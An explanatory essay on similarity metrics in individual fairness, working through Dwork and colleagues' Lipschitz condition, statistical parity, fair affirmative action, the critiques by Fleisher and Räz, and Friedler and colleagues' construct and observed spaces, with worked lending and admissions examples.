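# Similarity metrics in individual fairness: what they are for and how they can be learned

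## Treating like cases alike, and what an algorithm needs to do it

Individual fairness requires systems that make decisions about people to give similar outcomes to any two people who are similar for the task in question. Such systems include programs that screen loan applications or sort university applicants. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) stated this requirement mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness*. To apply it, a computer needs a similarity metric, which is a function that returns a number for every pair of people, measuring how far apart they are for that task. Dwork and colleagues assumed that such a function was available, but they called justifying that assumption one of the most challenging aspects of their framework and only sketched how to build one.

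### An old principle with a gap in it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), the idea that like cases deserve like treatment was the dominant view of equality from Plato and Aristotle until Rousseau. The entry cites passages in Plato's *Laws* and in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and *Politics*.

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats a just distribution as a proportion with four terms, two people and their two shares, in which the shares stand in the same ratio as the people. For example, if contribution is what counts in a business venture, a partner who put in twice as much as the other should get twice the profit. He writes that quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones.

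We can apply this principle once we know who is equal to whom, but it gives us no way to find that out. Aristotle knew this. He observes that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but people disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with excellence, so they can all accept the principle and still disagree about every actual case.

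Aristotle's discussion in the *Politics* partly answers the question of which differences between people should count. If several flute players are equally good, the better-born ones have no claim to the better flutes, because good birth doesn't make anyone play better. He argues that if any superiority could justify a claim, tall people could demand more political rights. The differences that matter depend on what is being distributed and what it is for. Two men who put in 99% and 1% of a venture's capital can therefore be unequal as investors but equal as citizens, because the state doesn't exist for the sake of property. A similarity metric depends on the task in the same way, so two people may be close together as borrowers but far apart as applicants for a nursing job.

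According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Equality, Moral and Social*, a statement that A and B are equal is incomplete until someone adds in what respect, since no two things outside mathematics and logic are equal in all respects. A society can choose the wrong respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle of treating like cases alike gave little help to critics of slavery or of the exclusion of the poor, because anyone who took slaves to be inferior by nature could treat them worse and still claim to follow it. Some critics of the principle conclude that it is empty, but Johnson and Jordan (2025) deny this in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*.

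### Classifiers and statistical parity

A classifier is a procedure that assigns people to outcomes based on features, which are recorded facts about each person, such as income, years in the current job and past missed payments. In the simplest case there are two possible outcomes, such as approve and refuse. Dwork and colleagues let the classifier give each person a probability of each outcome, say a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal, and then draw the decision at random with those odds. Randomising can give two nearly identical applicants nearly the same chance of a loan, whereas a strict cut-off would approve one and refuse the other if they fell just either side of the line.

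Some features are protected attributes, traits such as race, sex, religion or disability on which a decision should not discriminate. Much of the research on fair machine learning compares the groups that these attributes define. Its simplest measure is statistical parity, the requirement that each outcome go to groups in proportion to their share of the population. For two groups A and B and a decision to approve or refuse, this comes to

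P(approve | A) = P(approve | B),

where the bar means "given that the person belongs to". In practice people allow some slack. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, describe a common version that asks for the ratio of the two approval rates to stay above a threshold, often set at 0.8 to match the four-fifths rule in American law on disparate impact (practices that look neutral but fall harder on one group).

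Parity is easy to check, since an auditor needs only the decisions and the group labels. It also offers a benefit similar to privacy, because when parity holds exactly, learning that somebody was approved gives no information about her group.

But parity constrains averages, and a firm can satisfy it while plainly wronging particular people. Suppose a firm has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and 20 in each group are qualified. The firm has 40 interviews to offer and gives 20 to each group, as follows.

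| Applicants | Number | Interviews | Chance of an interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, qualified | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Group A, unqualified | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Group B, qualified | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Group B, unqualified | 80 | 20 | 25% |

Both groups have an interview rate of 20%, so statistical parity holds. Yet every qualified member of group B loses out to someone less qualified, and would have been interviewed if she had belonged to group A. Later applicants can be harmed too, because the interviews with group B go badly and leave the firm with a record that seems to justify inviting fewer people from B next year. Dwork and colleagues call this the self-fulfilling prophecy. They add that something like it apparently happens in firms that are audited on how many minority candidates they interview and take less care over which ones. Their evidence is a private communication from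 one scholar, Tal Zarsky, which shows that the worry is realistic but is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

This can also happen without malice. Suppose the firm picks carefully in group A but chooses at random in group B. Each member of B then has a 20% chance of an interview, and on average only 4 of the 20 people interviewed from B are qualified, compared with all 20 from A. Carey and Wu list this as a known drawback of parity, which they say "enables laziness". They note more generally that statistical measures of this kind give guarantees to the average member of a group, but not to individuals or even subgroups.

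An advertiser could exploit the subgroup problem. Dwork and colleagues imagine one who shows an advertisement at equal rates inside and outside a protected group, but chooses members who are likely to want the product and non-members who are very unlikely to want it. Exposure satisfies parity, but nearly everyone who clicks belongs to the protected group, so a click reveals the membership that parity seemed to hide.

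Comparing individuals would reveal the unfairness in the interview case. If qualification is what matters, a qualified applicant from A and a qualified applicant from B are alike for the task, and chances of 100% and 0% are not similar treatment. But to make this comparison, someone must first specify that qualification is what matters and measure it.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

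A simpler proposal is to remove race or sex from the data, in the belief that a program can't discriminate on information it doesn't have. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a text for Stanford's MS&E 125 course, calls this the folk theory of fair machine learning and gives the example of a dataset in which ZIP code (the American postal code) correlates with both race and the outcome. A model trained without the race column can still use ZIP code, so its predictions can differ between racial groups much as before.

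Deleting a feature does not remove its information if other features, alone or together, also carry it. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. People used such proxies to discriminate long before machine learning. In redlining, American lenders denied or limited services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were people of colour or poor, and a lender needed only an address to do it. Online data contains many more proxies. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2009 study, which they describe as somewhat informal, that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends, so deleting his own stated preference would not have concealed the information.

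Many features that are each a poor proxy for a deleted attribute can together predict it well. Suppose two groups are the same size and a feature follows a bell curve in each, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Guessing group membership from that feature alone will be right 54% of the time. With 100 such features, independent of each other, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right about 98% of the time. (The accuracy is Φ(δ√n/2), where n is the number of features, δ is the gap in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy rises more slowly, but a browsing history contains a very large number of them. If the deleted attribute helped to predict the outcome, training will tend to put weight on whatever combination of the remaining features stands in for it, without anyone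 intending or knowing it.

Deleting the protected attribute can also cause errors. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which one group steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An organisation that wants talent and knows only the majority's habits will select finance students, and so pick the wrong members of the smaller group. It needs to know group membership to see that a strong engineering student from the smaller group resembles a strong finance student from the majority. The "awareness" in the paper's title refers to a similarity measure informed by such facts, in contrast to "fairness through blindness".

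### Putting a number on likeness

A distance function d takes two people, x and y, and returns a number d(x, y). In individual fairness, 0 means that the system must treat the two alike, and a larger number leaves it more room to treat them differently. Mathematicians usually ask such a function to obey a few axioms, all familiar from distances on a map:

- The distance from any place to itself is zero.
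- The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x (symmetry).
- Going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) (the triangle inequality).

Distances are also never negative. The textbook definition of a metric further requires that two different points always lie some distance apart, as two places on a map do. For fairness, this condition has to be dropped, because the distance between two loan applicants who differ only in their surnames should be zero, even though they are different people.

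Suppose a panel puts applicants with test scores of 60 and 70 at distance zero, because ten points are too few to matter, and does the same for scores of 70 and 80. The triangle inequality then forces the distance between 60 and 80 to be zero as well, and a few more steps of this kind put all applicants at distance zero from each other. To avoid this, the panel has to give small differences small positive distances.

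Dwork and colleagues don't strictly require the triangle inequality, though several of their proofs use it. Omitting it has little effect on how people are treated. Their central rule, the Lipschitz condition, limits the difference in treatment between two people to the distance between them. If the first and second applicants' chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1, and the second and third applicants' by at most 0.1, then the first and third applicants' chances can differ by at most 0.2, whatever distance the panel assigns to that pair.

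One family of distance functions turns up so often in attempts to learn a metric that it needs an example here. The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, weights and mixes the features by means of a matrix before measuring. With two features, write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the differences between two people on each. The distance is

d(x, y) = √(m₁₁Δ₁² + 2m₁₂Δ₁Δ₂ + m₂₂Δ₂²).

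The numbers m₁₁ and m₂₂ set how much each feature counts, and m₁₂ sets how a difference in one feature adds to or offsets a difference in the other. The only restriction is that the expression under the root must never be negative. Mahalanobis derived the matrix from the spread of the data, so that a difference counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Fairness researchers use the name more loosely, for any matrix that meets the restriction.

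For example, the features might be a test score, measured in tens of points, and private coaching, measured in tens of hours. Ana scored 70 after 10 hours of coaching, Ben scored 80 after 20 hours, and Carla scored 80 after 10 hours.

| m₁₁, m₁₂, m₂₂ | Ana and Ben | Ana and Carla | Ben and Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

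The first matrix gives ordinary straight-line distance, and no two of the three applicants are alike. The second ignores coaching, so Ben and Carla, who have equal scores, must receive equal treatment. The third compares applicants only on their score minus their hours of coaching, which suits someone who believes that ten hours of coaching raise a score by about ten points. It makes Ana and Ben alike and sets Carla apart as the stronger candidate. All three matrices satisfy the axioms, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one over another. Specifying a matrix takes three numbers for two features but 1,275 for fifty, and few people could say what most of those 1,275 should be.

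The wrong similarity metric can do harm on a large scale. Carey and Wu describe a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a health-risk tool applied to roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. The tool used predicted health-care costs to measure how sick patients were. Black patients faced more barriers to care and so tended to have lower costs, which meant that a Black patient could receive the same score as a healthier white patient. Only 17.7% of the patients selected for extra help were Black; correcting the bias would have raised the figure to 46.5%. A system that treated patients with similar costs similarly would have been consistent, but it would have compared them in the wrong respect. Individual fairness therefore depends on having a good metric, and it is difficult to say where that metric should come from.

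## The rule that similar people get similar outcomes

Suppose a regulator has settled on a similarity metric for loan applications, so that every pair of applicants has a distance. Dwork and colleagues then express individual fairness as one inequality, the Lipschitz condition. Write M(x) for the odds that a classifier M gives to person x, d for the similarity metric, and D for a measure of the gap between two sets of odds. For every pair of people x and y,

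D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The Lipschitz condition requires that the gap between two people's odds be no larger than the distance between the people. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century German mathematician who studied functions that never change faster than a fixed rate.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021), a philosophical critique of the idea, gives an example from university admissions. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and went to the same school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric ignores wealth and puts them 0.01 apart. A system trained on past decisions gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The gap of 0.2 is twenty times what the condition allows. An auditor could find this violation from the probabilities and the metric alone, without knowing how the system works.

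The inequality limits how differently two people can be treated but doesn't require any difference, so a lender may give a strong applicant and a weak one the same chance of a loan. It also doesn't determine who should get the better chance. If chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0 satisfy the inequality for three people, then so do chances of 0.6, 0.7 and 1, because the gaps between them are the same.

### Two ways to measure the gap in treatment

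Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The first is the statistical distance, which is half the summed absolute differences between two probability distributions P and Q:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes a. In Fleisher's example the chances of admission differ by 0.2 and so do the chances of rejection, and half of 0.4 is 0.2. With two outcomes, the statistical distance is always just the difference between the two probabilities of approval.

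The second choice looks at ratios. For each outcome, divide the larger of the two probabilities by the smaller, then take the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. The two measures can disagree widely:

| Chances of approval | Statistical distance | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% and 70% | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 50% and 51% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% and 1.1% | 0.01 | 2.40 |

In the last row, one person is eleven times as likely to be approved as the other, yet the statistical distance between them is small. The relative distance therefore suits rare outcomes better. It also has no upper limit. The statistical distance never exceeds 1, so a metric that puts two people 1 apart places no limit on how differently a system treats them, and the panel that sets the metric has to fit every degree of difference between 0 and 1. The relative distance is stricter, since it is never smaller than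 the statistical distance for the same pair of odds. It is also used in differential privacy, a standard under which a database must give nearly the same odds of any answer whether or not it contains a particular person's record. The examples below use the statistical distance.

Both measures compare odds, and a system can lose the protection when it turns scores into decisions. Räz (2023) points out in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that a score may satisfy individual fairness while a decision based on a cut-off does not. The cut-off can fall between two nearly identical applicants. Drawing the decisions at random, with the scores as odds, avoids this. Dwork and colleagues prove that any later step that uses only the outcome of the draw preserves individual fairness.

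### Finding the best fair odds

A classifier that gives everyone the same odds always satisfies the Lipschitz condition, whatever the metric, because the left side of the inequality is then zero for every pair. Many other classifiers satisfy it too. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues bring in the interests of the decision-maker, through a loss function L(x, a) that gives the cost to the decision-maker when person x receives outcome a. The task is then to choose odds for everyone so as to

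minimise the average over people x of Σ M(x)(a) · L(x, a)

subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, with each person's probabilities adding up to 1. Here M(x)(a) is the probability that x receives outcome a, and the sum again runs over outcomes.

This is a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves such problems efficiently, but the number of constraints grows with the number of pairs, and 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. The solution covers only the people included in the linear program, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to new applicants is a further problem.

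A small case shows how the metric affects the result. Three people, A, B and C, apply for a loan, with d(A, B) = 0.1, d(B, C) = 0.3 and d(A, C) = 0.4. The lender loses 1 if it refuses A, 0.5 if it approves B and 1 if it approves C. Writing a, b and c for the three chances of approval, its expected total loss is

(1 − a) + 0.5b + c.

Without a fairness rule, the lender would approve A, refuse the others and lose nothing. Under the rule, the lender still always refuses C. Raising c by 0.1 would let the lender raise a and b by 0.1 too, but this would save 0.1 on A and lose 0.05 on B and 0.1 on C, a net loss of 0.05. With c at 0, the distances to C limit a to 0.4 and b to 0.3.

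The lender would also like to refuse B, but then A's chance could be at most 0.1. Raising B's chance by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the lender's loss, but it lets the lender raise A's chance by 0.1 too, which reduces the loss by 0.1. The lender therefore raises B's chance to the cap, and the best fair chances are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.

If the panel instead sets d(A, B) at 0.4 and changes nothing else, the lender can give A a 0.4 chance of a loan and B no chance.

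| Rule | A | B | C | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same odds for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lipschitz condition, d(A, B) = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lipschitz condition, d(A, B) = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

B's application and the lender's opinion of it are the same in the last two rows. B's chance falls from 0.3 to 0 only because one entry in the metric, d(A, B), is larger. Between those two settings, every 0.01 that the panel adds to d(A, B) lowers B's chance by 0.01 and saves the lender 0.005, so a lender with any influence over the metric has a reason to push for a larger distance.

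The rule can also hurt applicants the lender wants. In the example, A would be certain to get a loan without the rule, but now has a 60% chance of being refused because C is only 0.4 away.

Recent work often loosens the condition. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, warn that a few difficult pairs can force large changes to a whole classifier. One common relaxation applies the inequality only to people within a chosen distance of each other, and multiplies d by a constant that sets how strict it is. Zhao and Ng relax it further by giving each person a score, which is the gap between the prediction for that person and a weighted average of the predictions for their neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more.

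If every pair of neighbours satisfies the inequality, all these gaps are small, but small gaps don't guarantee that every pair satisfies it. For example, if a woman has a predicted chance of 0.5 and her two equally close neighbours have 0.2 and 0.8, she shows no gap because the differences cancel. Someone with no neighbours shows no gap either, so Zhao and Ng also report how many people have neighbours. The score can change when other people enter or leave the data, even if the person's own prediction stays the same.

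### When fairness to individuals brings parity between groups

The Lipschitz condition can force statistical parity between groups, even though it isn't defined in terms of groups. Whether it does depends on how far apart the groups are under the metric.

Suppose the metric puts strong and weak applicants 0.6 apart and applicants of the same strength 0 apart. In group T, 50% of applicants are strong, compared with 30% in group S. To make S match T, we would have to turn 20% of its members from weak to strong, moving each of them 0.6. The earthmover distance between the groups is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The name comes from picturing each group as a heap of earth. The distance is the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to reshape one heap into the other.

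Dwork and colleagues prove that under the Lipschitz condition the two groups' approval rates can't differ by more than the earthmover distance. In one proof, they pair off the members of S with members of T so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The condition limits the difference in treatment within each pair to the distance between its members, so the difference between the two group averages can't exceed the average distance, which is the earthmover distance.

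A classifier can reach this limit, provided no two people are more than 1 apart. In the example, a lender can approve strong applicants with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.2. It then approves 50% of T and 38% of S, which is the full gap of 0.12. The upper limit still holds with the relative distance, but Dwork and colleagues left open how close a classifier can come to it.

The Lipschitz condition therefore guarantees approximate parity only when the earthmover distance between the groups is small. In that case, individual and group fairness do not conflict. This qualifies a common claim in the later literature that the two are often mathematically incompatible. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim and cites a theoretical result that under common conditions both hold only in trivial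 cases. Whether they conflict in a given case depends partly on whoever sets the distances between members of different groups.

### Fair affirmative action

For groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues work through a lending example. A protected group S makes up 10% of the population and a group T the rest. The metric sorts everyone into two clusters, roughly by credit score, with tiny distances inside each cluster and large ones between them. In a population of 1,000 their proportions give these numbers:

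| | Low-score cluster | High-score cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group S | 90 | 10 |
| Group T | 90 | 810 |

Suppose a lender shows a good loan offer to the high-score cluster and a poorer one to the low-score cluster. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, yet 90% of T and only 10% of S see the good offer. A lender hostile to S could replace the poorer offer with an insulting advertisement that drives customers away. It would then lose most of S and keep most of T while still satisfying the condition.

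Adding statistical parity to the linear program doesn't help much. The low-score members of S would need about the same chance of the good offer as the high-score members of T. The low-score members of T are very close to the low-score members of S under the metric, so they would need about the same chance too, and everyone would end up with nearly the same chance. The lender's information about who is likely to repay would then have almost no effect on who gets the good offer.

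Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which requires parity between S and T and keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group but drops it between them. First, they match each member of S with a weighted mix of people in T. They choose the mixes so that together they cover T evenly, similar members of S get similar mixes, and the average distance between people and their matches is as small as possible. Then they solve the linear program for T alone, adjusting the lender's losses so that each person in T also represents the members of S matched with her. Each member of S receives the weighted average of her matches' odds.

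In the example, the ten high-score members of S match with high-score members of T. Each of the 90 low-score members of S matches with a mix of T's members, eight-ninths high-score and one-ninth low-score. If the program shows the good offer to all of T's high-score members and none of its low-score members, a low-score member of S sees it 89% of the time. Overall, 90% of each group sees it.

This disadvantages the 90 low-score members of T, who never see the good offer even though the metric places them very close to people in S who nearly always do. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes the trade-off as sacrificing individual fairness across groups to keep it within each of them. The matching limits this sacrifice, because the average violation of the condition between the groups can't exceed the average distance between people and their matches.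 It also stops a firm from reaching parity by picking weak members of S over strong ones, since the strong ones match with strong members of T.

Dwork and colleagues mention that preferential treatment can also be justified by changing the metric itself. If unequal access to resources has left some people's potential undeveloped, the strongest members of S may resemble the strongest members of T more than their records suggest. A corrected metric would bring the groups closer together, and parity would follow without any exception to the rule.

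### Treating everyone alike and badly

Dwork and colleagues present the Lipschitz condition as capturing what fairness means, but Fleisher offers two counterexamples in which a system satisfies the condition and still treats people unfairly. In the first, a system that advises a university on admissions recommends rejecting every applicant. It satisfies the condition because every difference in treatment is zero, yet the able students can complain of unfair treatment. In the second, a system that estimates the risk of reoffending starts out satisfying the condition, and its makers then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between scores stay the same, so the system still satisfies the condition, yet all the defendants can make the same complaint. To construct more such cases, Fleisher suggests taking any system that satisfies the condition and making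 things worse for everyone by the same arbitrary amount.

Fleisher rejects the reply that these decisions are wrong in some other way, perhaps unjust or harmful, but not unfair. John Rawls's influential theory treats justice as fairness, so the two are hard to separate, and on many accounts fair treatment must be justifiable to the person who receives it. If a rejected student called the decision unfair, we wouldn't feel the need to correct her wording. Fleisher adds that even if the reply worked, clearly wrong decisions could still satisfy individual fairness, so it would be a poor guide to making machine learning more ethical.

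Räz partly disagrees about what the examples show. He accepts that rejecting everyone may be unfair, but says it needn't be discrimination. On the definition he uses, discrimination means putting members of a socially salient group at a relative disadvantage because they belong to it. But a uniform change can be used to discriminate if a fixed cut-off is then applied. If many applicants from one group score just above the cut-off for being hired, an employer who lowers all scores slightly without moving the cut-off will exclude mainly that group.

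Another defence of the condition is that rejecting everyone usually hurts the decision-maker too; a university that did so, for example, would have no students. Dwork and colleagues always combine the condition with the aim of minimising the decision-maker's losses. In the three-applicant example, the lender loses 1 by rejecting everyone, when it could lose only 0.75. But this protects applicants only as far as the lender wants to lend to them, because the condition itself limits only the differences between their outcomes. If the lender lost 0.4 instead of 1 by refusing A, and the original metric stayed the same, the fair policy with the smallest loss would give A a 0.1 chance of a loan and B and C no chance.

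Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is at best a necessary condition of fairness, and even this is open to doubt. He reports that Johnson and Jordan (2018) objected to a very similar formal rule because it would forbid sharp cutoffs, such as a minimum driving age. Two people born a day apart are nearly the same age, but for one day only the older one may drive.

### Gerrymandering a fair score

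Räz uses "gerrymandering" to mean changing a system so that it still passes one test of fairness while doing worse on another. Dwork and colleagues had shown that a firm can do this while satisfying statistical parity. Räz proves that a firm can also do it while satisfying individual fairness, which was supposed to prevent such gerrymandering.

His method works because the Lipschitz condition only limits how large differences may be. If a scoring system satisfies the condition, it will still do so after any change that doesn't widen the gap between any two scores. Suppose an employer scores job applicants from 0 to 1. In one group, 60% of applicants score between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with 10% in another. Scores are spread evenly across that band, and 20% of each group score above it. The employer can reduce every score in the band to 0.4 and lower every score above it by 0.1. No gap widens,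 so the new scores still satisfy the condition, but the first group's average falls by 0.05 and the second's by only 0.025.

An employer can even reverse the order of applicants within a band. For the band from 0.5 to 0.6, it can fold the scale at 0.5, so that 0.5 stays the same, 0.55 becomes 0.45 and 0.6 becomes 0.4. Scores above the band drop by 0.2, and those below it don't change. Again no gap has grown, but the better candidates in the band now rank below the weaker ones. If one group is concentrated in that band, the employer can hire its weaker members and so set off the self-fulfilling prophecy, one of the abuses that Dwork and colleagues wanted the condition to rule out.

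These manipulations work against a group only if its scores are distributed differently from other groups' scores, so that it can be targeted through a particular band, and they hurt anyone else in that band. Folding makes the system less accurate, and an auditor can detect it by checking whether the order of applicants has changed. Räz is more worried about squeezing a band together, because it keeps people in order and could happen innocently when a firm groups scores into risk categories.

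The earthmover result also applies to manipulated systems, provided they satisfy the condition, so squeezing or folding cannot push two groups' average scores further apart than the earthmover distance between them. This protection is good when the metric places the groups close together and weakens as the distance grows. It does not preserve the order of people within a group.

### Metrics that permit everything

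Räz's other argument concerns the metric. If the data about each person include something unique, such as a fingerprint, a picture of the face or a complete DNA sequence, the discrete metric can put each person at distance 0 from herself and 1 from everyone else. Since the statistical distance between two people's odds is never more than 1, every classifier then satisfies the Lipschitz condition. A decision-maker can, in Räz's words, "treat all people as one pleases" and still claim to treat similar people similarly, because no two people count as similar. The opposite choice, a distance of 0 between everyone, permits only classifiers that give all people the same odds.

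An ordinary metric can have the same effect as the discrete metric if it covers many features. Suppose two loan applicants differ by only 0.1 on each of 100 features. The straight-line distance between them is the square root of 100 × 0.01, which is 1, so the condition no longer limits how differently a lender treats them. A designer who knows about this problem can avoid it by rescaling the distances or giving most features no weight.

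Räz argues that the rule becomes weak in the same way even when similarity is based on facts about people. He examines a version that requires the same odds only for people whose true chances, for example of repaying a loan, are the same. The more detailed the information about people, the fewer of them will share exactly the same true chance, and the rule doesn't constrain how people who nearly share it are treated.

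However, rich data does not by itself make the condition empty. As Räz acknowledges, that depends on how much weight the metric gives to the features that distinguish individuals. A lender might have every applicant's fingerprint, but if the metric ignores fingerprints, they do not justify treating two otherwise similar borrowers differently.

### Combining the condition with other requirements

The best reply to these objections is to treat the Lipschitz condition as one constraint among several, not as the definition of fairness. Fleisher himself recommends this. He takes a clear violation as evidence that a system is unfair, and compliance as evidence that it is fair, though other findings can override the evidence from compliance. He also argues that the metric depends on earlier moral judgments and may inherit human bias. Räz also recommends combining the condition with measures of group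 fairness. Benítez-Peña and colleagues hold that neither kind is sufficient alone, since individual fairness may preserve social inequalities that the metric reflects. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) raises the possibility that enforcing individual fairness alone could worsen disparities between groups, because the same consistency requirement may restrict predictions for some subgroups more than for others.

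Different abuses call for different additional rules. Statistical parity doesn't rule out a university that rejects everyone, because it accepts 0% of each group. Requiring the university to fill a fixed number of places would. The remedy for inflated risk scores is to check them against outcomes, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk go on to reoffend. Statistical parity does help against an employer who squeezes the scores in a band where one group is concentrated. A rule against changing the order of applicants prevents folding. Räz suggests that this rule may be appropriate in some settings, and questions why fairness should depend on distances in particular.

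An earlier version of his paper, Räz (2022), went further and described an ideal where someone sets the right odds for each person individually, weighing merit, group membership and anything else that matters. This would leave no room for manipulation, but unlike a metric that compares people by their features, it gives no guidance about new applicants. Räz dropped the proposal from the published version.

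None of these additions can make up for a metric that puts everyone far apart, because the Lipschitz condition then has no effect. But a small change to the metric can make the condition constrain decisions again. If all three loan applicants are at distance 1 from each other, the lender approves A, refuses B and C, and loses nothing. If the panel then reduces only d(A, B), to 0.1, the lender still approves A but has to give B a 90% chance of approval.

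## What the similarity metric is supposed to measure

Dwork and colleagues allow the person who sets the distance between two loan applicants to regard it as a fact about the applicants, a summary of what most people would accept, or a policy.

### Fact, consensus or policy

Ideally, they write, the metric expresses ground truth, meaning how alike two people really are for the task. If creditworthiness is what matters for a loan, two equally creditworthy borrowers are at distance zero even if nobody knows it, and a regulator who puts them far apart has made a mistake.

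Usually nobody has access to the ground truth, so Dwork and colleagues accept the best approximation society can agree on, and they expect most real metrics to be such approximations. Citing Rawls, they assume the metric is public and open to discussion and continual refinement.

They also foresee cases in which people deliberately "adjust" or "make up" a metric. For example, some American college admissions offices add points to disadvantaged students' scores on the SAT, a standardised test. The corrected metric mentioned earlier is a more systematic version. The designer looks for the metric that departs least from the original distances while bringing two groups close enough together for parity to follow. Because the designer has worked backwards from the outcome, complying with such a metric is not independent evidence that the outcome is fair.

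The mathematics is the same whether the metric rests on facts alone or also on moral judgment, but the difference matters to a rejected applicant. She can challenge a factual claim with evidence, such as repayment records. If a college adds 50 points to her score and she thinks it should add 100, she may also need a moral argument.

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They did not want the company making the decisions to write it. In their advertising example, an advertising network holds the personal data and sorts the customers, while the credit-card company only states how much each possible assignment would cost it. The company can still choose its market. Under a single metric of creditworthiness, one advertiser can look for people with poor credit and another for people with good credit.

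Many organisations already use a metric, such as a credit score or a formula that combines grades and test results, and Dwork and colleagues want them to publish it. They also suggest starting from AALIM, an IBM medical research project that searched heart scans, heart sounds and physicians' reports for similar patients, so that a doctor could see what colleagues had concluded about those patients. Fleisher doubts that AALIM's approach would transfer, because a measure built for diagnosis is unlikely to contain the moral judgments that a fairness metric needs.

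### The traits that matter and the traits on record

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why the ground truth is so hard to get. They distinguish the traits on which a decision-maker would like to base a decision from the features that somebody has managed to record. They call the first set the construct space and the second the observed space. Their examples include these:

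| What the decision-maker predicts | Trait that matters | Recorded stand-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance in college | Intelligence | IQ score |
| Performance in college | Success in high school | Grade average |
| Reoffending | Propensity to commit crime | Family history of crime |
| Reoffending | Aversion to risk | Age |
| Productivity at work | Knowledge of the job | Years of experience |

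Some of these stand-ins are remote from the trait. A family history of crime, for instance, consists of facts about other people.

Friedler and colleagues define fairness as giving outcomes that are close together to people who are close together in the construct space. A computer can use only the observed space, so its designer has to make an assumption about how the two spaces are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two rival assumptions.

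Under "what you see is what you get", we assume that the distance between any two people's recorded features differs from their true distance by at most a small amount, say 0.01. If a classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the recorded distances, the difference in how it treats any two people is then at most their true distance plus 0.01.

Under the "we're all equal" assumption, every group has nearly the same distribution of the traits that matter, so the earthmover distance between any two groups in the construct space is close to zero. Friedler and colleagues note that people can accept this assumption for two reasons, though the mathematics is the same for both. They may believe that the groups really are equal, or that the groups differ because of things their members couldn't control, such as the quality of the neighbourhood school, and that a decision-maker should therefore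 treat them as equal.

If the groups are equal but their recorded scores are not, the difference came from the recording. Friedler and colleagues call it structural bias when the step from traits to records distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. They cite research finding that the SAT's verbal questions function differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on the score's validity as a measure of their ability.

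Both assumptions can be true at once only if the groups are also similar in the recorded data. For example, if two groups are within 0.02 of each other in the construct space, and recording changes no distance by more than 0.01, they are within 0.03 of each other in the data. A larger gap in the data means that at least one assumption is false, but we can't tell which from the recorded scores alone.

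### Two students of equal ability

Maria and Tom are equally able. Tom went to a well-funded school and scored 1400 on the SAT, while Maria went to a poorly funded one and scored 1200. The college divides the difference in scores by 400 to get a distance of 0.5, although their true distance is 0.

A college that assumes "what you see is what you get" will accept the distance of 0.5. It can then give Tom an 80% chance of admission and Maria 30%. An auditor using the same metric will find nothing wrong, even though the two students are equally able and their chances differ by 50 percentage points. The error is in the distance, so enforcing the Lipschitz condition more strictly would not help.

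A college that assumes "we're all equal" compares the average scores from the two kinds of school. If they differ by 200 points, it attributes the whole gap to the schools and adds 200 points to Maria's score. The distance between her and Tom then falls to 0, which is correct, but only because Maria's own disadvantage happens to match the average. If the averages differed by 120 points, her adjusted score would be 1320 and the distance would be 0.2. If a student from Maria's school had paid for the same tutoring as Tom, the adjustment would raise her score too much. The assumption is about whole groups, so a college can't use it to determine how able a particular student is.

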